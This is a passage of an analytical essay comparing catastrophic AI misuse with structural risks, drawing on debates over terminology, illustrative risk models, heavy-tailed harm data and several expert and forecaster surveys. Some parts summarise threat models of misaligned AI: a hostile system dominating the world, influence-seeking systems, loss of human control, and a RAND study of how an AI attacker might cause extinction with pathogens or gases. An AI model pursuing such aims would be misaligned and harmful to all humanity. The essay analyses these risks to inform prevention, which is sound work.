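Krueger, an AI researcher, objects to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. He argues that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable and excuses people who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted the result. Hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, and Krueger expects a more ordinary kind of recklessness, with somewhat selfish people accepting a small risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves. He thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like the risk from climate change.

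The law already makes finer distinctions, between people who want a harm, know it will follow from something else they want, knowingly risk causing it, or fail to notice a risk they should have noticed. A developer that released a model despite believing it had a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster would be reckless, even though it didn't want the disaster.

Several researchers defended the old terms in the discussion of Krueger's post. Rohin Shah pointed out that people describe the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" sounds more like a claim that no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. If Shah is right, Krueger's preferred term could excuse the people Krueger wants to hold responsible.

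Byrnes argued that newcomers also need a way to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against its developers' wishes from one whose developers wanted that result. In his experience, many people assume that any talk of extinction is about the second case. For mixed cases, Rob Bensinger suggested that if someone tries to become a dictator but loses control of the AI, the result should count as an accident, because the person's wishes no longer affect what happens. This rule doesn't help classify an attack by a terrorist whose success depends on a developer's haste.

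A broad definition of structural risk creates a different problem. Kilian divides structural risks into three categories:

- **Antecedent structural causes** are existing conditions that shape AI, such as a race that leads a company to release an untested model.
- **Antecedent AI system causes** are ways in which AI changes the conditions for other harms, for example by making it easier to design a biological weapon.
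- **Deleterious feedback loops** are cycles that reinforce themselves, as when companies race, governments invest more for fear of falling behind, and the companies then race harder.

Kilian attributes all three to trust, power and incentives, and traces these forces from individuals up to relations between states, which helps reveal causes that are easy to miss. For instance, a voter's distrust of the news can make propaganda more effective, and a government that responds with its own propaganda can deepen that distrust.

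But Kilian's second category includes someone using AI to design a biological weapon, which is one of the clearest examples of misuse. If every harm with a structural cause counted as structural, misuse would almost disappear as a category, because every attacker depends on tools and opportunities that other people created. Structural risk would then be larger by definition, whatever the evidence about terrorists or developers. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake, because every race consists of deliberate decisions, and a broad enough definition of misuse could therefore include most structural risk.

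Clarke and Whittlestone avoid both mistakes by treating structure mainly as a perspective that we can apply to any risk. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk is structural, but we can still ask how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much that risk would fall if people had different incentives. They accept that someone could define structural risks as those where such causes matter most, but the category would have vague boundaries. In a later comment, Clarke says that harm can come from malicious intent, incompetence or incentives, and often comes from a complicated mixture of all three.

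Their objection means that dividing the total risk into separate shares requires a convention like the Shapley value, but the causes can still be compared. In the first example, changing the incentives that produce a race would reduce the risk by 7 points, and removing malicious intent would reduce it by 4. Both figures can be correct even though they overlap.

The categories can still be useful when their boundaries are vague, because they point to different remedies. A commenter on Krueger's post gives the example of guns. Better safety procedures prevent someone from mistaking a real gun for a film prop, laws and security can prevent school shootings, and better relations between countries can prevent wars. Grey and Segerie accept that most real risks combine several causes, but they keep their categories because the categories help show where intervention might work.

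After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI introduced a rule that tests pause automatically when staff leave a problem unresolved. The rule could stop OpenAI's own agents from causing another breach, but it would not stop a terrorist who uses an open-weight model, or keep a competitor from skipping such a rule to save time.

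## How does the answer depend on the size of the harm and the length of time considered?

The causes overlap, but we can still compare how much each contributes. The result depends on whether we look five or twenty-five years ahead, and whether we ask about a million deaths or the end of human control.

### Five years or twenty-five

Suppose, with invented numbers, that misuse has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe every year. Structural risk starts at only 0.05 per cent a year, but it rises steadily and doubles every four years as institutions hand more decisions to AI. The chance of at least one catastrophe from each cause then grows as follows:

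| Period | Misuse | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 10 years | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| 15 years | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| 20 years | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| 25 years | 11.8% | 19.5% |

After five years, the cumulative risk from misuse is about six times the cumulative structural risk, but after twenty-five years the totals are about 12 per cent for misuse and 20 per cent for structural effects. The annual structural risk overtakes the annual misuse risk after 13 years, but the totals cross only after 21 because misuse risk was higher in the earlier years. In year 15, misuse therefore accounts for more of the risk so far, while structural effects account for more of the risk over the next ten years.

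Structural risk overtakes misuse only if it keeps doubling for long enough, and the doubling cannot continue forever because the annual risk would pass 100 per cent after 44 years. If structural risk levels off after 12 years, at 0.4 per cent a year, its total after 25 years is 7 per cent and it never overtakes misuse. If it levels off after 16 years, at 0.8 per cent a year, it still overtakes misuse, but not until year 28.

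Better defences against structural risk can also undo the reversal. Institutions that slowed its doubling to once every eight years would cut its 25-year total to about 4 per cent. Better defences against attackers would have the opposite effect. If they halved the misuse risk every ten years, structural risk would overtake it in year 17. But misuse risk could also grow as AI makes more people capable of an attack. If it doubled every eight years, its 25-year total would be 36 per cent, well above that of structural risk. Nobody has enough data to say which of these scenarios is closest to the truth.

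### From $100 billion to a tenth of humanity

A single cyberattack could cause $100 billion in damage without killing anyone. The American economy produces more than $80 billion worth of goods and services a day, so an attack that stopped a quarter of it for five days would do that much damage. Malicious software costs almost nothing to copy, so an attack could also reach that total through moderate losses at thousands of companies. A crash caused by trading systems could do as much damage. If economic losses count, then, both malicious use and structural effects are more likely to cause something that qualifies as a catastrophe.

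Killing a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, is far harder than causing a smaller catastrophe. An attacker with bombs or drones needs more of them to kill more people. Harm that reaches hundreds of millions almost has to grow on its own, as it does when a disease spreads or a war escalates.

Harm that multiplies tends to have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most events are small but a few very large ones account for most of the total. Human height does not, since nobody is twice as tall as the median adult. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 7,900 battle deaths in wars between states since 1823, but 16.6 million in the Second World War, about 2,100 times as many.

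Clauset and colleagues also found that escalation was essential for wars to become so large, and that length alone explained little. In civil wars since 1946, the fighting was about as likely to become ten times deadlier from one year to the next as ten times less deadly. The largest civil wars tended to calm down, but wars between states carried a persistent risk of further escalation. The evidence for wars between states is thinner, with only 97 year-to-year changes. If the finding holds, AI could make war much deadlier by making escalation more likely, even if it caused no additional wars.

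In the simplest heavy-tailed distribution, a power law, the chance that an event kills at least *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−*a*). Every tenfold increase in deaths then makes an event rarer by the same factor, 10^*a*. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, take values of *a* from earlier research, 0.5 for terrorism with biological or chemical weapons and 0.41 for war. With these values, larger events become rarer quite slowly:

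| Deaths | Terrorism: times rarer than an attack that kills a million | War: times rarer than a war that kills a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million or more | 3 | 2.6 |
| 800 million or more | 28 | 15 |
| 5 billion or more | 71 | 33 |

If this is right, most of the expected deaths come from the rarest events, even for someone who cares only about people alive today. But in other data, attacks become rarer much faster as the number of deaths rises. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) covers 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks of all kinds between 1968 and 2007. Its result corresponds to an *a* of about 1.4, so each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack 25 times rarer. An attack that killed a million people would then be about 3,400 times rarer than one on the scale of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000. With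 an *a* of 0.5, it would be only 18 times rarer.

Neither value is a reliable guide to engineered pandemics, because bombs and guns do not multiply as pathogens do, and the record of biological attacks consists mostly of hoaxes, threats and failures. Still, Clauset and Woodard give a reason not to be reassured by a long series of small attacks. The attacks of 11 September killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest event, yet they estimate that an attack of that size had an 11 to 35 per cent chance of happening during the 40 years.

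Researchers also disagree about how heavy the tail is for deaths from natural pandemics. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) examines about 2,500 years of outbreaks and finds a tail so heavy that the fitted distribution has no finite average, although the world's population limits the actual number of deaths. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalyses the data and finds that distributions with thinner tails could fit them equally well.

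The choice of distribution matters most when estimating the risk of the most extreme harms. *Can a war cause human extinction?* quotes a power-law estimate, based on the political scientist Bear Braumoeller's work, that any given war has a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing at least 8 billion combatants. There have never been anywhere near that many combatants, so the formula is clearly being applied beyond the range where it describes real wars. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* reports that fitting 111 other types of distribution to past deaths gave astronomically low chances of extinction from war or terrorism. The historical record is therefore compatible with either a small but serious risk or practically none, and it comes from a world without advanced AI.

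### Why extinction is harder still

To kill everyone, an attacker would have to reach the last survivors. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND Corporation scientist Michael Vermeer describes what a team he led found when it looked for ways an AI could cause extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thought even the world's 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors.

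Vermeer's team studied an AI attacker and found that its most plausible weapons were either a combination of pathogens or a few hundred million tons of greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide. With pathogens, the attacker would have to find communities that had isolated themselves. With gases, it would have to hide industrial production from the rest of the world. Either way, it would have to keep working after society had begun to collapse. Terrorists would face the same physical obstacles and would also have to survive their own weapon.

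Biology adds further obstacles. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that some people may have rare genetic resistance, and that diseases that kill faster often spread less well. But the Western Abenaki, a Native American people, lost 98 per cent of their population after contact with European diseases. No known disease combines extreme lethality, easy transmission and resistance to treatment, but each trait exists in nature, and engineers might be able to combine them.

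A terrorist might need to do less if another danger were already threatening humanity. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* describes "spoiler attacks", which obstruct measures against some other existential risk. Such an attack could be quite small, but it would have to come at a critical moment.

Permanent loss of human control is also a difficult goal for an attacker. Someone who seized power with AI would have to keep it from rivals, successors and possibly the AI systems themselves for as long as humanity lasted. Gradual disempowerment would persist without anyone enforcing it if AI removed people's means of recovery. Raising the threshold from a million deaths to an existential catastrophe therefore excludes lone actors and small groups first, leaving states, would-be dictators, structural risk and misalignment.

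However, raising the threshold of harm does not strengthen the case for every structural risk. Nuclear war might be the most likely way for competition to lead to 100 million deaths, but it is much less likely to kill everyone.

### Present deaths and future generations

A million deaths and lasting authoritarian rule have no common unit of harm, but they can be crudely compared in years of life. If each victim loses 40 years, a million deaths remove 40 million years of life. A billion people under a repressive government for 50 years live through a total of 50 billion years of repression. By this measure, the two harms are equal if repression reduces the value of each year by 0.08 per cent.

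Many people would consider repression far worse than that. Others would reject the calculation, because people under a dictatorship can still love their families and hope for change, while the dead have lost everything. A loss of human control that leaves people comfortable is even harder to quantify.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts most weight on what humanity could lose in the future, which he calls its long-term potential. This weighting can change how the risk from malicious use compares with the risk from structural effects.

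Counting future people can reverse the ranking of two risks, even if their probabilities stay the same. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a pandemic that kills 80 million people, and a 1 per cent chance of a permanent loss of control that kills nobody. If only present deaths count, the pandemic is the larger risk, with 8 million expected deaths against none. But about 130 million children are born each year, and at that rate 1.3 trillion people will be born over the next 10,000 years. If losing control made each of their lives a tenth worse, a 1 per cent chance of it would be as bad as losing 1.3 billion lives.

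Concern for future generations is a reason to prevent permanent harm, whatever its cause. It would give enormous weight to preventing an engineered pandemic that caused extinction, just as it would to preventing permanent harm from structural effects. It is a reason to prioritise structural risk only if structural risk is more likely to cause permanent harm.

Ord's estimates do not settle this. He puts the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from "unaligned artificial intelligence", 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, and says each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. He also mentions a "slow slide into an AI-controlled future" and the deliberate misuse of powerful AI, but gives no separate figures for them. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* lists at least five kinds of AI catastrophe,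 including misuse and structural risk, that the 1 in 10 might or might not include.

Even the clearest of these figures for deliberate harm, a risk of 1 in 30 over a century, is disputed. It works out to about 340 in a million each year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolated from past attacks and wars and estimated only about 2 in a million a year for extinction from bioterrorism and biological warfare together. They call their estimates rough guesses and warn that past data leave out the main future danger, which is technology that makes such weapons much easier to build.

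*Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) examines Ord's arguments for his 1 in 30 estimate and finds too little support for it. Like Amodei, Ord fears that as access to biotechnology widens, someone who wants mass destruction will get it. Thorstad replies that this doesn't show the technology will allow anyone to end civilisation. Ord himself notes that societies recovered after plague killed a quarter to half of their people. A commenter objects that biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it is now, and that no present evidence could prove it. That is a good reason not to dismiss the risk, but it doesn't help us choose between estimates of 1 in 30 and 1 in 3,000.

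*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) also questions how much the distant future should count. If humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction every century, it will last only four more centuries on average after surviving this one, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1 per cent. A high estimate of lasting risk therefore makes the future worth less, which weakens the argument that preventing one catastrophe matters more than almost anything else.

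The argument is much weaker if the danger is temporary. Even a one-in-ten chance that the risk will soon fall from 20 to 0.1 per cent raises the expected gain from four centuries to more than a hundred centuries. Whether the risk from AI will fall is an open question. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that several of the dangers they discuss could return at later stages, even long after the first AGI.

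### Warning and recovery

An attack is usually visible, so it can prompt people to prevent the next one. Covid, whatever its origin, was a recent test of how well people respond to a visible disaster. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord calls it a warning shot and finds the response mixed. Scientists produced several vaccines within a year, while the fastest earlier vaccine had taken ten years by his count. But people united against the threat for only a few months before old political divisions returned, and he finds British and American spending on defence against future pandemics disappointing.

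A strong response to an attack can create dangers of its own. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses Ord's term "risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or recovery harder, without being a catastrophe itself. AI surveillance is one of the paper's examples. After a deadly attack, voters might accept surveillance they would otherwise reject, and a later government might never give it up.

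Slow harms, such as those in Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, may have no single event that alerts people. Each step might seem tolerable, so people may respond too late. Ord uses "catastrophe" to mean a single decisive event, and Kasirzadeh objects in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that this definition overlooks these harms.

But slow harms also leave more time to act. If people lost their influence over thirty years and noticed only in the twentieth, they would still have ten years to respond, while a pandemic can spread around the world in weeks. Climate change shows that people can partly correct a slow problem. Ord reports that the world is no longer on the path of very high emissions that many of the worst predictions were based on, and he partly credits deliberate efforts to cut emissions.

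The comparison between climate change and AI is only partly reassuring. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide and temperature, but they have no agreed measure of how much influence people have over their institutions. Rising temperatures also don't directly weaken voters or strikers, whereas growing dependence on AI might. Ten years of warning would be much less useful if people had already lost most of their bargaining power when it came.

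## Which of the two do experts and forecasters rate higher?

In a study published in June 2026, experts rated weapons and cyberattacks slightly more likely than competition and the concentration of power to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The difference is too small to show that experts consider misuse the greater danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech led the study.

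### Three rounds of questions

The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers in between. In September 2025 the experts gave their ratings and could explain them in writing. In October and November they saw charts of the group's ratings, read the written reasons and could change their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

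Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the others, and the written reasons can clear up disagreements caused only by misreading a definition. But agreement in the last round is not independent confirmation, because participants had already seen the group's views.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

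Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the groups were much smaller than 272. Weapons and cyberattacks had 84 raters, power centralisation had 80 and competitive dynamics had 68.

### Weapons, power and competition

The category closest to catastrophic misuse is the use of AI to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or cause mass harm. Two others are close to structural risk. Competitive dynamics covers developers and states that race one another and are more likely to release unsafe systems as a result. Power centralisation covers the concentration of power and wealth among those who own or control powerful AI. Saeri and colleagues report these averages:

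| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations | Mean severity, business as usual (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% | 3.49 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% | 3.47 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% | 3.49 |

The intervals show how much each average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but they leave out uncertainty about the future, which is a much larger problem.

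All three intervals overlap. The average for weapons is 4.4 percentage points higher than the average for competition. If separate groups of experts had rated the two risks, the 95 per cent interval for that gap would run from about −3 to 12 points, so competition might well come first in another sample. Some experts probably rated both risks, and comparing each person's two answers would be a more exact test.

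Mean severity, which takes all five levels of harm into account, gives even less reason to rank the three risks. Weapons and competition are equal on this measure. Experts thought competition a little less likely to end in catastrophe, but they expected its non-catastrophic outcomes to be somewhat worse.

They also expected precautions to help most against competition, whose figure falls by more than half, compared with about two-fifths for weapons and power centralisation. This may still be consistent with the racing argument that nobody can fix the problem alone, because the second scenario assumes that organisations and governments in general take precautions. The experts may therefore have rated competition as if part of the problem were already solved.

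Saeri and colleagues suggest other explanations for the largest reductions. Some measures may already be under way, and a risk that starts high has more room to fall. The second explanation cannot account for the difference between competition and weapons, because the risk from weapons started higher. The scenario's description was also deliberately brief, so experts may have imagined very different policies.

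Even with precautions, the experts put five risks above 10 per cent. Dangerous capabilities, environmental harm, and weapons and cyberattacks are at 12 per cent, and power centralisation and "inequality and unemployment" are at 11. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often in the best position to profit from it. With reasonable precautions, then, the experts again rated weapons and two of the structural risks almost equally.

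All participants could also choose up to three risks that worried them most, including risks outside their own field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of the 272 participants, and power centralisation came second with 23.5 per cent, a difference of about nine people. Competition was not among the five most common choices, although its mean severity was among the five highest.

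### Why the percentages cannot be added

The figures for power centralisation and competition add up to 34.6 per cent, well above the 21.0 per cent for weapons. This doesn't establish that structural risk is larger, because the sum counts a catastrophe twice if it belongs to both categories.

The true total depends on how often the two risks would occur together:

| Relation between power centralisation and competition | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
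|---|---|
| Every catastrophe from competition also involves power centralisation | 18.0% |
| The two are independent | 31.6% |
| They never occur together | 34.6% |

Structural risk ranks below weapons in the first case and above them in the other two. The experts did not estimate how often the risks would coincide, so their answers are consistent with either ranking.

Adding categories makes the problem worse. The study also lists two other kinds of malicious use, disinformation and fraud, and several other structural risks, such as inequality and governance failure. Whichever danger the researchers divide into more categories will have the larger sum. Saeri and colleagues warn that nobody estimated the chance of at least one catastrophe across the whole list. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 85 per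 cent, but the real risks are probably correlated, so the chance could be far lower.

The highest figure in the study, 21.5 per cent, is for "dangerous capabilities", a category that belongs to neither side. It covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through malicious use, misalignment or failure. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could fit both this category and the one for weapons. Counting all of it as misuse, or all of it as misalignment, could change the overall comparison by more than the gap between the figures for weapons and competition.

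The weapons category also mixes misuse with structural effects. It ranges from lone attackers with ordinary AI tools to states' autonomous weapons programmes, which a government may pursue only because its rivals do. An expert who feared an arms race could have expressed that fear under weapons, competition or both.

### What the experts may have had in mind

In this study, a catastrophe can involve no deaths, because the top level of harm includes losses of at least $100 billion, the collapse of infrastructure across a continent, permanent authoritarian rule and a total surveillance state, as well as more than a million deaths. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level that applied.

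An expert could therefore give both weapons and power centralisation high figures, the first because of an expensive cyberattack and the second because of a dictatorship. The published averages don't separate these outcomes, so we can't tell from them what chance the experts gave to a million deaths. The outcomes also aren't equally bad. Saeri and colleagues accept that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, 18 per cent for power centralisation could mean more expected harm than 21 per cent for weapons.

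Other factors may also tilt the study's ratings towards misuse over structural effects. People can picture a security disaster more easily than a gradual change in society, according to the study, which could raise the ratings for weapons. The five-year period also leaves out most of the time in which gradual disempowerment would happen.

The selection of experts may also have affected the ratings. The team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them took part. Many of the other participants came through a public form or professional networks, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Only nine participants said they worked at a frontier AI company. Experts also rated risks in their own fields, such as bioweapons or competition. If they exaggerate the dangers they study, the comparison will be skewed unless each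 group exaggerates by the same amount, and we have no reason to expect that.

The averages can also hide disagreement. If nine of ten experts give a risk a 1 per cent chance and the other gives it 90 per cent, the average is 9.9 per cent, although almost all of them think the risk is small. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes, especially for risks without historical precedent, including power centralisation, misalignment and dangerous capabilities. They also warn that these experts are specialists rather than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. Earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than forecasters do.

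### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked them about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 70 per cent. The public's figure was 35 per cent.

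Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

Deliberate weaponisation ranks low, but forecasters may still consider misuse likely, because most cyberattacks are also deliberate. Infrastructure failures and wars can also have structural causes. The ranking shows how often forecasters expected each cause, not how likely each is to kill a million people. The threshold is only 50 deaths, which an ordinary transport disaster could meet.

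The panel also considered an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. Forecasters gave separate estimates for slow progress, where AI remains a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, where by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
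|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists said faster progress is more dangerous because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. Some doubted that any catastrophe would become that deadly, because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

These forecasts do not divide the extra risk from rapid progress among its possible causes. They could support the structural view if competition is what makes progress rapid. If a race were the only difference between the two scenarios, it would account for 8 percentage points of risk by 2100. But rapid progress also gives attackers better tools, and much of the extra risk may come from AI's greater abilities, which a single developer without rivals could eventually reach.

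The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30 per cent if it is slow. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine. Others treated the main dangers outside AI as largely separate. One forecaster might therefore count a nuclear war as an AI catastrophe while another might not, which is the problem of mixed causes discussed earlier.

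One of the panel's questions is more closely related to the loss of human influence. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Those who expected more such cases cited better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. Even this forecast does not clearly favour structural risk, because leaders who dismantle a democracy usually do so on purpose.

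### A check on the Delphi figures

The two studies can be compared roughly. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters both give a one-in-four chance that an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage will happen by 2031, if it happens by 2050 at all. Multiplying this by each group's estimate for 2050 gives a chance by 2031 of about 16 per cent for experts and 18 per cent for superforecasters. These figures are approximate because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products.

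In the Delphi study, experts gave weapons and cyberattacks alone a 21 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. This is higher than the forecasters' estimate for a much milder event from any AI cause. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, since a worse event from one cause should be no more likely than a milder event from all causes. Different participants may partly explain the gap, and the Delphi study also counts political and social harms that the forecasters' question leaves out.

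Some Delphi experts may also have added up many small losses instead of imagining a single disaster. In explaining a rating for discrimination by AI, one wrote that it would be difficult to keep its cost below $20 billion a year. Such totals reach $100 billion quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI to grow from $25 billion in 2026 to $46 billion in 2031, even if AI progresses slowly. The total for 2026 to 2030 would be about $170 billion, without any event that most people would call a catastrophe. Much of this would be fraud, which the Delphi study rated separately, but the example shows how much the percentages could depend on how an expert read the question.

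The Delphi study's absolute figures are therefore a poor guide to the chance of mass death. Its comparison between risks may be more reliable, because every expert used the same scale, but only if the misreadings affected the ratings of misuse and structural risks about equally.

### Five scenarios in 2020

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett carried out an earlier survey that came closer to comparing the two dangers. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked these researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of each of five scenarios:

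- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Several AI systems that learned to seek influence during training cause a disaster once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue easily measured goals instead of what people really want, and people permanently lose some of their influence.
- Developments in AI lead to a war between humans that would not otherwise have been catastrophic.
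- People misuse AI intentionally, outside a war of that kind.

The median probability was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for every scenario, and 20 per cent for a catch-all option covering other scenarios. Individual estimates varied widely despite the similar medians. For each scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, while 89 per cent of respondents gave at least two of the options a probability of 10 per cent or less. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

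The result depends on whether war counts as structural risk or misuse. Each of the five scenarios had an average probability between 15 and 18 per cent, and averages, unlike medians, can be added. If war and the pursuit of easily measured goals both count as structural, structural risk is about twice as large as misuse. If war counts as misuse because people start it deliberately, misuse is about twice as large as the remaining structural scenario. Neither total includes the two scenarios that are most clearly about misalignment, and the one about easily measured goals also involves misalignment.

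Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* notes a slight tendency for researchers to worry more about the dangers closest to their work. People in government and policy gave somewhat more weight to war and misuse, while technical researchers gave somewhat more to AI systems that optimise for the wrong thing. The difference was roughly 10 against 15 per cent. This is about as large as the gap between weapons and competition in the Delphi study, so a survey's mix of professions could decide which danger ranks first. The blog's author had expected war and misuse to rank higher, because they could kill people before more speculative forms of AI exist.

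In a second survey from this period, *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) asked experts in the public and private sectors to judge the likelihood and impact of different developments in AI. The respondents were more concerned about alignment failures and influence-seeking AI systems. They were less certain about a scenario with one powerful AI agent, and expected a world with many. That finding makes interactions between systems more relevant, but it doesn't show whether malicious people or competitive pressure would cause more harm.

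### AI Impacts and the wider research community

AI Impacts surveys a much broader group. For its fourth survey, published in September 2026, it invited nearly 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and analysed 1,580 responses. The respondents answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10 per cent, and the average was 18.3 per cent.

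That question combines every cause, including a terrorist's pathogen, a war and a gradual loss of control, so the 10 per cent figure does not show whether respondents considered malicious use or structural effects the larger risk.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes an earlier round of the survey, from 2023, in which each participant answered one of three similar questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment. One version concerned only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The medians for the three versions were 5 or 10 per cent, and the answers were mostly consistent. If researchers had thought that deliberate misuse added a lot to the risk, a question about all causes should have produced clearly higher answers than one about loss of control. But people often give similar answers to similar questions, even when one is much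 narrower, so this is only weak evidence that researchers consider misuse unimportant.

In the same survey, more than half of the researchers thought substantial or extreme concern was justified about several scenarios, including AI spreading misinformation, strengthening authoritarian control and worsening inequality. The first two can be deliberate, and the third is mostly structural. But someone can be extremely concerned about inequality without expecting it to kill a million people, so these answers don't show how likely the researchers think a catastrophe is.

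### Why the surveys differ

The results vary partly because the surveys use different thresholds and periods and question different groups of people. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. They may be less worried because they don't know the arguments, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them. Either way, a survey of safety researchers will probably give higher estimates of total risk than one of AI researchers in general.

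The way a survey divides up the risk affects the comparison more directly. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett offered three scenarios about misalignment, one about war and one about misuse. The Delphi study had three categories for malicious people and six for social, economic and environmental harm. Respondents who are unsure may spread their probability fairly evenly over the options they see, which would give the type of risk with more options a larger total. That would explain the near-equal medians in 2020, although respondents with strong but opposite views could also have produced them.

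None of these surveys asked which of the two dangers is larger, and a more recent one does not separate them either. Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that most saw the major risks in how people might use AI and in what its spread could do to society, rather than in loss of control over AI.

To compare the two sources of risk directly, a survey would have to give the same people one threshold for catastrophe and one time period. They would then estimate separately how much the risk would fall without malicious intent, without pressure from rivals, and without dependence on AI.

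## Does it matter for policy which is larger?

Knowing which danger is larger would help governments less than it might seem. A government that wants to prevent a catastrophe should put any additional money or effort where it removes the most risk, which could be the smaller danger if that one is easier to reduce.

### When the smaller risk deserves more money

Suppose, with invented numbers, that structural risk has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over the next ten years and misuse has a 4 per cent chance. A government has $3 billion to spend. Each billion achieves less than the one before, because the government starts with the most effective measures:

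| Risk removed, in percentage points | Misuse | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|
| By the first billion | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| By the second billion | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| By the third billion | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The best plan is to spend $2 billion on misuse and $1 billion on structural risk, which would remove 3.2 points of risk. Spending all $3 billion on the larger risk would remove only 1.6 points. If the government found a fourth billion, it should spend it on structural risk, where it would remove 0.5 points, compared with 0.4 for misuse.

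The size of a risk still matters, because it limits what any policy can achieve. In this example, no policy against misuse could remove more than 4 points. Some remedies also do little when only partly carried out. A treaty, for example, may change little until the last major power signs it. Suppose the $3 billion could instead pay for negotiations that would cut structural risk by 5 points if they succeeded and by nothing if they failed. The negotiations would be the better choice if their chance of success was above 64 per cent.

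Nobody has measured how much real policies reduce these risks. The experts in the Delphi study expected precautions to help most against competition, although misuse may look easier to reduce because its remedies are more familiar.

### Remedies for misuse

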